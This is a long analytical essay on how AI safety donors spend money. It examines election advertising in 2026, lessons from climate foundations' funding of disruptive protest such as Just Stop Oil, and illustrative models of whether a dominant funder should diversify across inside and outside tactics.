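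Campaigns had these advantages long before 2025, so they don't explain why the money arrived when it did. Leading the Future's launch explains the timing much better. It also partly explains the choice of tactic, since the obvious reply to an attack advertisement is another advertisement. Tarbell's fund gives the hypothesis some separate support, because it also pays professionals for a fixed period but isn't a direct answer to a super PAC. If Leading the Future shrinks before 2028, a stronger test will be whether pro-safety donors keep spending on elections.

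### Pressure from voters or from donors

Election spending is outside work because it affects politicians through their fear of losing votes, but it requires few citizens to take part. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic, OpenAI and their leading investors in an "incredibly small group" of companies and individuals trying to buy influence. By its count, this group gave more than $180 million to political committees and to non-profits that can hide their donors.

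That total includes money spent both for and against stronger rules, and in New York the two sides spent millions opposing each other. The organisation's complaint about concentrated influence still applies to both sides. A politician who supports an AI law because Anthropic's staff might fund her next campaign is responding to donors, even if most voters agree with her.

Eliosoff's reasoning suggests a more democratic role for such money. If a politician wants to support a popular law but fears an industry super PAC, a rival donor can make supporting it safer. This defence works only while the donor and most voters want the same thing, because a donor could also use the money to promote a law that voters dislike.

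Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes residents approving moratoriums and bans, some in response to particular projects. These results are clearer evidence of public opinion than any congressional race, because people voted on the data centres themselves. We can infer less from them about support for measures against extinction risk, since someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use.

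### Whether donors can stay nonpartisan

Public First tried hard to work with both parties. Its first advertisements supported two Republicans, Ricketts and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee (The Spokesman-Review). In July it announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown also began giving to Republican causes (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). In Florida's 25th District, Public First supported the Republican while Leading the Future supported the Democrat.

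The field's attack spending was much more one-sided. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Attack spending is probably a better measure of partisanship than total spending, which includes the $15 million for Bores in a Democratic primary that couldn't help Democrats beat Republicans.

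According to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), Guardrails Alliance presented its autumn campaign as aimed at both parties, but four of its five general-election targets were Republicans. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, urged Democrats to take up the issue "boldly". Some Democrats objected to the group's attacks on their colleagues and warned that it might help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

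Alexander Berger and a colleague at Coefficient called partisan framing a mistake in 2025. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues instead that partisan support rarely damages a policy that is already popular. Its examples include conservatives who praised Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock surveillance cameras, though they disliked him. It also argues that Donald Trump retreated on tariffs after fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. These cases show that partisan support doesn't always spoil an issue, but garrison chose them to make the point, and other pressures may have moved Trump too.

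The elections can't settle this dispute. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost, but many other Republicans also lost that year, so these defeats don't prove that conservatives reject AI safeguards. Legislation also still needs votes from both parties. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, plus Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

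Funders could support separate groups on the left and the right. According to garrison, groups seldom refuse money because a donor also funds the other side, except perhaps when the donor is a famous partisan such as George Soros or Charles Koch. Dustin Moskovitz, who has feared retribution for his national political work, may be closer to being such a donor than most AI safety funders are, so conservative groups might accept money more readily from someone else.

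## What happened when donors funded disruptive climate protest

Pro-safety donors who bought advertising in 2026 instead of paying organisers made much the same choice as large American climate foundations made years earlier. But since 2019 some climate donors have backed the Climate Emergency Fund, a small charity that supports groups that block roads, interrupt sports matches and throw soup at paintings, so there is now some evidence of what funding disruptive protest can achieve.

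### How climate foundations divided their money

In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) classified 2,502 climate and energy grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 large American foundations made between 2011 and 2015. He reported that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the $230.4 million he lists for them is 41% of the total. Most of the 20 were national groups that specialise in policy analysis, lobbying and lawsuits.

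His four categories for public mobilisation add up to about $43.5 million, or 8% of the total. About $26 million of that went to the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental groups. Grants specifically to oppose the Keystone XL oil pipeline, the target of some of the period's best-known protests, came to $155,000. Protesters may have received more through general grants, and some foundations' records had gaps, but civil disobedience can't have received much.

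Foundation funding doesn't fully explain why environmental groups preferred inside work. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council got only 16% of its 2017 revenue from foundations and nearly 75% from members, other individual donors and bequests. A group with that much independent income could have organised more protests if its leaders had wanted to. Nisbet also cites a 2007 study by Delfin and Tang, who found that the same foundations supported local activists as well as national centrist groups.

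### The lesson of cap and trade

Between 2008 and 2011, a network of foundations gave more than $368 million for climate work but made very few grants for grassroots organising. One of its main goals was a cap-and-trade law, under which the government would limit total carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Environmental groups and large companies negotiated a detailed plan together, and the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill in June 2009. That summer, activists from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted members of Congress at public meetings. The bill's supporters rushed together a publicity campaign, but the effort to pass a law failed in the Senate in July 2010, with no Republicans in favour.

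*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) blamed the defeat partly on this reliance on private bargaining. Skocpol compared it with the health reform campaign, which succeeded in the same Congress after its supporters invested in a broad organising coalition. She still thought compromises with business were necessary, but argued they couldn't succeed without a wider movement pressing politicians to act.

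Others preferred different explanations. The climate blogger Joe Romm blamed President Obama's lack of leadership, and many environmentalists blamed the recession. Mike Tidwell, a climate organiser who wrote Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, accepted that both mattered but sided with Skocpol, adding that ordinary people couldn't understand the bill or see how they would benefit. Grist's *Beyond baby steps* objected that passing a bill was at most half of what was needed, because a weak carbon price would no longer do enough to limit warming. Unusually for a funder's employee, Luers (2013), who worked at the Skoll Global Threats Fund, attributed the lack of public engagement partly to philanthropy's own priorities.

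Skocpol compared only two campaigns, and she acknowledged that the Senate's 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats made the defeat unsurprising. She also attributed the opponents' power to their influence inside the Republican Party rather than to general popularity. A larger climate movement made up mostly of Democrats would have lacked that influence. Her evidence therefore supports organising the voters whom undecided senators fear more than it supports funding protest in general.

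Some large foundations spent more on organising afterwards, though Nisbet found that smaller funders drove much of the change. This spending did not provide a steady source of money for disruptive protest.

### A fund for disruptive groups

The documentary filmmaker Rory Kennedy and the entrepreneur Trevor Neilson had the idea for the Climate Emergency Fund after a 2018 wildfire in California. They founded it in 2019 with Aileen Getty, an heiress to the Getty oil fortune, and her adviser Sarah Ezzy. Getty gave the first $600,000, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. One of the first groups the fund supported was Extinction Rebellion, a network that began in Britain and used mass civil disobedience.

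The Climate Emergency Fund had granted $22.5 million to 156 organisations by April 2026, according to its *Case Statement* (2026). It granted $5.0 million in 2022, $3.5 million in 2023, $4.3 million in 2024 and $4.1 million in 2025. Grants typically range from $50,000 to $100,000, and most of the money pays organisers' wages. The fund has no endowment and raises its budget from about 5,800 donors. It often supplies more than half of a grantee's budget, so its grantees can depend on one funder as much as many AI safety groups do.

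The fund's staff look for experienced leaders, a plan for growth, and a structure in which volunteers can act without waiting for a head office. Since early 2022 they have also required groups to use disruptive tactics or directly support others that do. Disruption doesn't have to be illegal. Margaret Klein Salamon, who ran the fund until March 2026, counts interrupting a politician's speech as disruptive.

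The fund defends this rule with its own figures on press coverage. Its median disruptive grantee received 135 media mentions, compared with 8 for the others, and 3.04 mentions per $1,000 granted, compared with 0.11. The share of grantees that staff graded B− or better doubled from 40% in 2021 to 80% in 2022. But the grades partly reward media coverage, so choosing groups that attract more of it was almost certain to raise them. The higher grades are therefore weak evidence that the fund had become better at changing policy.

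The IRS denies charitable status to organisations that plan illegal acts, so the fund has to keep some distance from its grantees' more confrontational actions. It can fund training, recruitment, public education and wages, but not illegal acts. The separation is partly a matter of accounting, since a group whose wages the fund covers can spend its other income on a blockade. "We sort of protect the funders," Kennedy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describing another purpose of the arrangement.

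More donors seem to want that protection. The Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports a 5,000% rise in the number of anonymous gifts but doesn't give the starting figure. The distance also has a drawback. Ezzy said the fund didn't know in advance that activists would throw soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in 2022, so it had no chance to object.

### Just Stop Oil and the founders' doubts

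The soup-throwers belonged to Just Stop Oil, a British group that launched in April 2022 and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. The Climate Emergency Fund gave it more than $1 million in seed money. The fund supplied roughly 90% of the group's budget in the first year and half in the second. It also provided most of the starting money for the A22 Network, which links similar groups in several countries.

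By 2023, three of the four founders had doubts about the direction these groups or the fund had taken. Getty had wanted to support many kinds of street protest, including protests by worried mothers, and said the narrower focus "just didn't align with my values". She and Ezzy left the board that year. Neilson called Just Stop Oil's slow marches through London "performative" and "counterproductive", according to *Just Stop Oil donor admits tactics are FAILING and 'counterproductive'* (Cutler, 2023), a report for the broadcaster GB News. Evidently, donors who support disruption in principle can dislike what their grantees do a year later.

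Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won its demand. The Labour Party had promised in 2023 to issue no new licences, and kept to that policy after winning the general election in July 2024. The group's protests came before the promise, but Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, concluded that nobody can say whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign.

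### Attention without much understanding

Berglund and colleagues found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. According to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?*, a peaceful Extinction Rebellion march drew 30,000 people to Parliament Square in April 2023. Much smaller Just Stop Oil protests that month, including one that interrupted a snooker championship, got more coverage.

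Few people learned what Just Stop Oil wanted. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but that can't explain a gap this large. Only about 14% of articles about the group mentioned oil and gas licences. Over time, reporters quoted activists less and annoyed members of the public more. In a separate poll, 16% of people had a favourable view of the group.

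The campaign may still have helped to put licences on the political agenda. The number of newspaper articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Public opinion at first turned against a ban on new licences. Supporters outnumbered opponents in May 2023, but opponents led by July. Supporters were ahead again by February 2025.

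Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because Conservative voters shifted most and few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. But ministers had used the group in those arguments, and one called Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. Voters could have turned against the ban because they associated it with unpopular protesters, even without knowing exactly what the protesters wanted.

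### The motorway protests and Friends of the Earth

The best-known study of Just Stop Oil tested whether its protests helped a more moderate group, the radical flank effect that Haines saw in donations to civil rights organisations. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, had already produced this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who read about animal-rights or climate campaigns. The Just Stop Oil study was a harder test because it looked at real protests.

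*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more their support for Friends of the Earth tended to increase.

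Social Change Lab, the British research organisation that ran the study, acknowledged that the UN climate summit COP27, held at the same time, could have raised support for every environmental group. But it argued that the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil pointed to a separate effect of the protests, because greater awareness didn't go with greater support for climate policies. If anything, that relationship was slightly negative, but it could easily have been chance.

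The protests may account for roughly a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 points, compared with a recorded rise of 0.06. If that share also applies to the percentages, the protests added less than one percentage point to Friends of the Earth's support, and the summit or something else added the rest.

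Even this finding is uncertain, because the first survey asked about both groups together, which may have made Friends of the Earth look more reasonable by comparison. Social Change Lab also receives grants from the Climate Emergency Fund, which helped start Just Stop Oil, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance and published their data.

In a larger German study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. After a month of heavier coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments on left-leaning sites became more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted,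 while comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. They found no lasting benefit to Fridays for Future. People who comment on news sites aren't typical voters, but the study covers years of real coverage, which the British survey couldn't.

Disruption doesn't seem to turn people against the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain read about either peaceful rallies or blockades and vandalism. The harsher tactics made people think less of the activists but didn't reduce support for the wider climate movement. Together, these studies suggest that a large backlash and a large benefit are both unlikely, at least for a cause as familiar as climate change.

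### Prison sentences and protest laws

Surveys of public attitudes don't measure what happens to the protesters. Police made more than 3,000 arrests at Just Stop Oil's actions over two years. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison for joining a Zoom call to plan disruption, according to Big Issue. A small rise in Friends of the Earth's popularity has to be weighed against the years that activists, rather than donors, spend in prison.

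Just Stop Oil's protests may also have left campaigners in other groups with less freedom. Politicians cited the group when they argued for stronger police and court powers, though they had begun making that argument before it existed. In February 2022, 63% of the public already supported measures in a government bill against tactics such as blocking roads, so Just Stop Oil can't be responsible for the whole crackdown.

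Views on punishment seem to depend on which protesters people have in mind. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about nonviolent but disruptive protest, without naming a group, only 29% of respondents favoured prison. They cite a 2024 poll in which a majority welcomed the sentences for Just Stop Oil activists, but Big Issue reported that most people found the sentences too harsh. If the poll is right, an unpopular group can weaken public sympathy for protesters' rights even when it doesn't weaken support for the cause.

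The risk of arrest also limits who can take part. The Green politician Caroline Lucas said in Prospect that Extinction Rebellion had made many people feel excluded because not everyone can risk arrest.

### How many tonnes of carbon a dollar of protest saves

The Climate Emergency Fund argues that protest is an extraordinarily cheap way to cut emissions. It estimates the emissions prevented per dollar by multiplying the emissions that a policy will prevent by the share of credit that protesters deserve, then dividing by what the protesters spent.

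| Campaign and policy | Spending | Assumed share of credit | Claimed tonnes saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise Movement, US Inflation Reduction Act | $37 million | 20% | 35.1 |
| Protests against Senator Joe Manchin, same act | $200,000 | 0.1% | 32.5 |
| Just Stop Oil, end of new North Sea licences | $6.3 million | 10% | 27.3 |

The shares of credit differ by a factor of 200, yet all three results are about 30 tonnes per dollar. The fund doesn't derive the shares from evidence, even though the conclusion depends almost entirely on them. If Just Stop Oil deserved 0.1% of the credit instead of 10%, its figure would fall to 0.27 tonnes. The estimate also assumes that Britain would otherwise have extracted 4 billion barrels of oil, and that imports won't replace any of it.

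Evaluators that compare climate charities have faced the same difficulty. In 2021 Giving Green estimated that a dollar spent on protest could prevent 6 tonnes of emissions through its effect on legislation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, credited the Clean Air Task Force, a professional policy group, with 0.1 to 1 tonne per dollar. Protest looks 6 to 60 times as effective per dollar on those figures, but the comparison holds only if both evaluators divided the credit correctly. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) highlights projects that are much closer to inside work, including advocacy for climate innovation in Europe and early support for the "Ecoright", conservatives who favour environmental action.

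### Could disruption work for AI safety?

These results apply more directly to Stop AI's blockades than to PauseAI's lawful protests. The Climate Emergency Fund's press figures should still worry PauseAI's donors, because they suggest that lawful marches get little coverage. PauseAI could copy some of the fund's legal disruptive tactics, such as interrupting speeches, and keep its rule against breaking the law.

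A radical flank effect is less likely for AI because the movement is small. Social Change Lab warned that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell moderates from radicals. Half of the British public supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests. No moderate AI safety group is nearly as well known, and PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people. Someone annoyed by a Stop AI blockade would probably have no familiar moderate group to support. Officials do know the field's think tanks and might find them more reasonable by comparison, but none of these studies tested the effect on officials.

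Like climate protesters, AI protesters don't start with an indifferent public. Among Berglund's respondents, 82% called climate change important. For both groups, it is harder to build support for a specific demand, such as Just Stop Oil's "no new licences" or a halt to AI training. Just Stop Oil explained its demand poorly, even though it was simpler than most proposals for AI.

AI safety has the most to lose from partisan opposition. By 2010 Republican politicians had largely united against climate laws, helped by conservative foundations that had spent more than $550 million over the previous decade opposing most kinds of government regulation. AI companies also have well-funded political allies, but voters and politicians haven't divided as clearly by party over AI. In Germany, disruptive protests made right-leaning commenters view moderate climate activists less favourably. If AI protests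 caused a similar reaction in the United States, AI safety bills could lose the Republican votes they need in the Senate.

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have some reason to favour disruption. Twelve years passed between the collapse of cap and trade and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and they can't wait that long for another attempt. Labour made its promise much sooner, about 13 months after Just Stop Oil launched. But the promise mattered only because Labour won the next election, and AI protesters can't count on a sympathetic party being about to take power.

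The largest practical difference between climate donors and AI safety donors may be their ties to the industry being protested. Getty's inheritance came from an oil company that her family sold in the 1980s, whereas much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on the future value of companies that protesters want to stop. Climate donors may therefore pay for disruptive protest against the AI industry before AI safety donors do. In 2026, the Climate Emergency Fund plans to target data centres that run on fossil fuels, and it expects that fight to start the next mass climate movement. A local group opposing a gas-powered data centre can apply to the fund without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

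## Whether a dominant funder should spread money across tactics

Coefficient Giving could leave outside work to climate donors, election donors and the few individuals who already pay for it. The case for funding some of it anyway rests on four premises: that each extra dollar spent on one tactic does less good than the last, that nobody knows which tactics will work, that a dominant funder's mistakes affect the whole field, and that other donors won't pay for what it leaves out.

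### Worldview diversification

Coefficient already reasons in a similar way about causes. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy worked on farm animals, global health and catastrophic risks at the same time. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and wanted to put significant money behind each worldview he found highly plausible. He thought this made sense when a funder was very unsure which worldview was best and returns to funding any one of them diminished strongly.

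His rough guess for causes like AI risk was that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder can choose among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one, and the whole budget does 10 there. Spreading the budget evenly across all ten does 14. Putting everything into the best worldview does more good than spreading evenly only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

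Karnofsky also imagined people with different values agreeing, before any of them knew who would be rich, that whoever ended up with far more money would fund some of the others' causes. Under his guess about returns, a rich person who kept the agreement would still do at least half the good they could have done by their own standards. A safety researcher and a protest organiser might make the same agreement if neither knew which of them a billionaire would support.

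The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* still applies the idea to causes, not tactics. It now gives most weight to the argument that worldviews may involve such different values that no common scale can rank them. That argument doesn't carry over to tactics, because a march and a research paper can both be meant to make the same catastrophe less likely, and a funder could in principle compare them. The case for spreading money across tactics therefore has to rely on diminishing returns and uncertainty about facts.

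### A model with 100 units of money

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money and gives x to inside work and y to outside work. Inside work does 3√x units of good, and outside work does q√y. Because of the square roots, a tactic needs four times as much money to do twice as much good. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

If a funder spends x on inside work and y on outside work, an extra unit of money does 3/(2√x) of good in inside work and q/(2√y) in outside work. The best split makes these equal, which gives outside work a share of q²/(9 + q²). If q is 1, inside work does three times as much good for the same money, but outside work should still get 10 of the 100 units. That split does 31.6 units of good (3√90 + √10), compared with 30 for inside work alone. An even split does only 28.3, so diversifying too much can be worse than funding only inside work.

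Now suppose outside work might backfire, so that q is 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its average is 0.8, and the best share for outside work falls to about 7%.

| Chance that outside work succeeds | Average q | Best share for outside work | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 31% | 36.1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 18% | 33.1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 7% | 31.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3% | 30.4 |
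| One-third or less | 0 or less | 0% | 30.0 |

A funder who knew for certain that q was 0.8 would choose the same 7%. In this model, then, uncertainty alone is no reason to diversify, and all the benefit of diversifying comes from diminishing returns.

Uncertainty matters more if the funder can learn about q before dividing its budget. If it could find out whether q was 2 or −1, it would give outside work 31% if q was 2 and nothing if q was −1, for an expected 33.6 units of good. It could spend up to about 15 of its 100 units on finding out and still do as well as it would with the 7% split. A pilot campaign would reveal much less, but it might still be worth more than the 1 unit the funder gains by diversifying without new information.

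### Adding other donors and the effects of one tactic on another

Other donors' spending changes the best split. If q is 1 and other donors already give 5 units to outside work, the dominant funder should give outside work 5.5 units instead of 10. If they give it more than about 11, the dominant funder should give it nothing. But other donors also fund inside work, which lowers the returns to further inside spending. If they give 80 units to inside work and 5 to outside work, the dominant funder should raise its outside spending to 13.5.

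Tactics can also help or hinder each other. Outside work can make inside work more effective, for instance by giving officials a reason to call the experts. Adding 0.1√(xy) to the total represents this effect. At a 90–10 split, the added term is worth 3 units, about as much as outside work contributes by itself. With this term included, the best share for outside work rises from 10% to 23%. Even if outside work's only benefit were helping inside work, it should still get about 8%.

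If the term is −0.1√(xy) because protests embarrass the experts, the best share is zero, even when q is 1. Knowing how campaigns affect the field's policy experts is therefore at least as important to a funder as knowing what campaigns achieve directly. The climate studies found at most small effects on moderate groups' popularity and didn't test the effect on officials. Jason Green-Lowe's formula, which multiplies the quality of a field's ideas by the power of its advocacy, is an extreme case. If quality and power each had square-root returns, the funder should split its money evenly between them.

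### Whether returns diminish

Karnofsky thought in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably pay for the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk. Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The field has grown since 2016 and can use more money, but returns to inside work have probably fallen. Karnofsky's guess implies that returns fall faster than they would if output grew with the square root of spending. Using the curve implied by his guess in the model raises the best share for outside work from 10% to 17% when inside work is three times as productive as outside work.

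Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that difficulty hiring grantmakers had held those grants back. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. That shortage of projects suggests diminishing returns to technical research, but having too few grantmakers is a reason not to take on another tactic.

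*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the field's new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. If small protest grants take as long to investigate as large research grants, spending 10% of the money on them could take far more than 10% of the staff's time. In the model, diversifying raises the total by only about 5%, and the extra work could easily outweigh that gain.

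Outside work may also have increasing returns at first. A dozen volunteers outside an office may achieve nothing, but a few thousand might worry a minister. Suppose q is 1 and outside work does no good until it reaches a minimum budget. If that minimum is 36 units, funding both kinds of work yields 3√64 + √36 = 30, the same as funding inside work alone. The funder should therefore pay the minimum if it is below 36 and give outside work nothing if it is higher. A funder who spreads small grants over many protest groups may do worse than one who gives a single group enough to be effective or funds no protest.

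### Whether anyone knows which tactics will work

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI with the wrong goals taking control, but the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seventeen people can't represent a field, but some of them may have been right, and a funder still has to decide which ones to believe.

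The model also leaves out the possibility that different tactics may succeed in different futures. Suppose existing inside work would prevent a catastrophe in 30 of 100 possible futures. A new think tank might succeed in ten, but if all ten are among those 30, it adds nothing. A protest movement might succeed in only four and still be the better choice if inside work would fail in all four. In one such future, officials might believe the experts but not act until voters complain. This is a better argument for funding a mix of tactics than uncertainty alone, although a funder would have to explain why a campaign could succeed where private advice had failed.

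Better forecasts might reduce the uncertainty. A commenter on Chen's November 2026 questions for grantmakers wrote that AI systems were now superhuman forecasters and could estimate the odds of a crash at Anthropic. A funder could also ask them how likely a legislature is to pass a bill with and without a planned campaign. Funders could check the forecasters' record against legislative votes, but the effect of a protest on public opinion is much harder to score.

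### How one funder's mistakes spread

By Favaloro's account, Open Philanthropy struggled to hire, which left technical safety groups with fewer chances of a grant. This is a small example of one organisation's problems affecting a whole field. A dominant funder's mistakes could also affect which careers people choose, because 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

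Funding more tactics wouldn't fix a funder's mistakes if the same staff chose all the grants. If Coefficient's grantmakers misjudge lobbying groups, as Green-Lowe believed, they could easily give a larger lobbying budget to the wrong groups. The field also needs more people who choose grants independently of each other.

Independent decisions also have a drawback. Suppose each funder rejects 30% of good projects and approves 10% of harmful ones, and funders make these mistakes independently.

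| Arrangement | Chance that a good project gets no money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 10% |
| Three funders, any of whom can pay | 2.7% | 27% |
| Five funders, any of whom can pay | 0.2% | 41% |
| Five funders, two of whom must agree | 3.1% | 8.1% |

If any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value may take it, even if all the others correctly think it harmful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" and argued that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. In AI safety, one enthusiastic donor could pay for a reckless campaign that makes officials distrust every group in the field.

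Requiring two of the five funders to agree does better than a single funder on both kinds of mistake. The advantage shrinks if the funders ask the same advisers, because they will then make the same mistakes. The rule would also slow urgent grants. A funder could reserve the rule for work whose failure could hurt other groups, such as a blockade or a partisan advertising campaign, and let a single grantmaker approve a lawful march.

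A dominant funder can also do harm by being too pessimistic. If smaller donors treat its refusal as a warning, one mistaken rejection can end a good project. So the unilateralist's curse gives funders a reason to consult each other, but little reason for them all to defer to the largest one.

### Whether other donors will fill the gap

Pro-safety committees have already filled the gap in election advertising. They spent $44.4 million on the midterms, about 4.4% of Coefficient's expected $1 billion. But each kind of outside work has its own diminishing returns, and money spent on candidate advertisements doesn't train volunteer organisers. Organising remains underfunded, with groups like PauseAI still running on a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

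New donors may help spread money across tactics. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, guessed that Anthropic's wealth would reach many separate donors, who would make more and smaller grants than Open Philanthropy did. Grassroots groups can use small grants well. But these donors may be unreliable funders of protest, because they have ties to Anthropic and depend on its share price.

Gaps can also persist because donors wait for each other. Lightcone Commons, the shared grantmaking platform, explains on its website that investors want to be first into a good company because early money buys more shares, while donors prefer to pay last. If someone else covers a good project, donors can spend their own money on things that only they care about. Three donors may therefore all like a protest group and still leave it unfunded.

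### Backing the best guess

A funder might object that it should support whatever it thinks will do the most good, an objection Karnofsky took seriously. Investors diversify partly because losing everything would ruin them, but a charity whose grants fail doesn't go bankrupt in the same way. It can aim for the most good on average and accept a high chance of achieving nothing. Even a 1% chance that one option was 10,000 times better than the others would justify putting everything into it.

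Few people would claim that research is 10,000 times better than campaigning, but the objection can succeed with a much smaller difference. If inside work is ten times as productive as outside work in the model, the best outside share is only 1%, and the funder gains about half a percent by diversifying, which isn't worth a grantmaker's time. A funder who rejects outside work for this reason should explain why it thinks the difference is that large.

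Karnofsky also argued that working in several areas prepares a funder to change its mind. If a crisis persuaded Coefficient that public pressure was now essential, it would need staff who already knew which organisers were competent. Staff could learn this by making a few modest grants beforehand. This benefit is greatest for a large organisation with many staff. Karnofsky didn't think someone giving $100,000 a year needed to diversify, so a small donor who believes in protest can reasonably fund only protest.

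### Money that tames or discredits a group

A large grant could make a protest group more cautious or lead its members to lose trust in it. The history of civil rights funding suggests the danger is greatest when a group has no other large donor. A group that criticises Anthropic might also look compromised if its money came from Anthropic's early investors.

A funder could limit its grant to a quarter of a group's budget. A group that raised $200,000 elsewhere could then receive about $67,000. The group could still refuse the funder's advice, but Coefficient has usually preferred much larger grants. To protect a group's independence, Coefficient would have to make smaller grants or let someone else make them.

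### Paying both sides of a dispute

A donor who funds both a research institute and protesters who attack the institute's partners may seem to want control of the whole argument. Wang's Stanford Review article described a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups. The accusation of a coordinated campaign would have been much easier to believe if one donor had funded them all.

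Chen defended a smaller version of this practice. His team charges AI companies more than other clients, which helps it subsidise groups such as protest organisers. He thought somebody else could reasonably open a San Francisco venue that refused to work with the companies, though he probably wouldn't donate to it. Using the companies' money to help their critics is harder to condemn if everyone knows about it.

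Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy's grantees often disagreed and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. This is a good answer to the charge that a funder dictates its grantees' opinions, provided the funder publishes the grants and lets the groups argue in public. It doesn't answer critics who think one donor shouldn't have so much influence over a debate, however fairly the donor uses it, and the donor would have to give up some control to satisfy them.

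### Remedies and who keeps control

Muehlhauser hoped that AI safety would eventually have several funders as large as Good Ventures, with different strengths and strategies. He thought a broader mix of strategies would make the field healthier and more resilient. With new large funders, both the money and the judgement about how to spend it would come from more sources. Coefficient can't create such funders, but it can change how it and its donors use the money they already have.

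| Remedy | Who makes the new choices | What the original donor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | Regrantors choose the grants | The aims, the budgets and whether the programme continues |
| Independent endowment | Trustees choose the grants | The founding rules and the first trustees |
| Unrestricted multi-year support | Grantees choose their tactics | Which groups receive money and whether to renew |
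| Matching small gifts | Small donors choose among eligible groups | Eligibility, the matching rate and the limit |
| Declaring what it won't fund | Other donors decide whether to step in | All of its own grants |

Donors give up less control by regranting than it may seem. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* explains that regrantors decide based on the original donor's objectives. A donor who dislikes protest can say so at the start or close the programme later. The sums have also been small. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each on average.

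Small grants can still matter a great deal. *Regranting in 2026* describes one that paid for five weeks of a researcher's time. He went on to found Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and has raised more than $2 million. Other examples include $25,000 for the researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 for the research platform Neuronpedia. Advocates of regranting naturally pick successes as examples, and all three grants supported research. If the regrantors are mostly researchers, many of them could independently decide to fund the same tactic.

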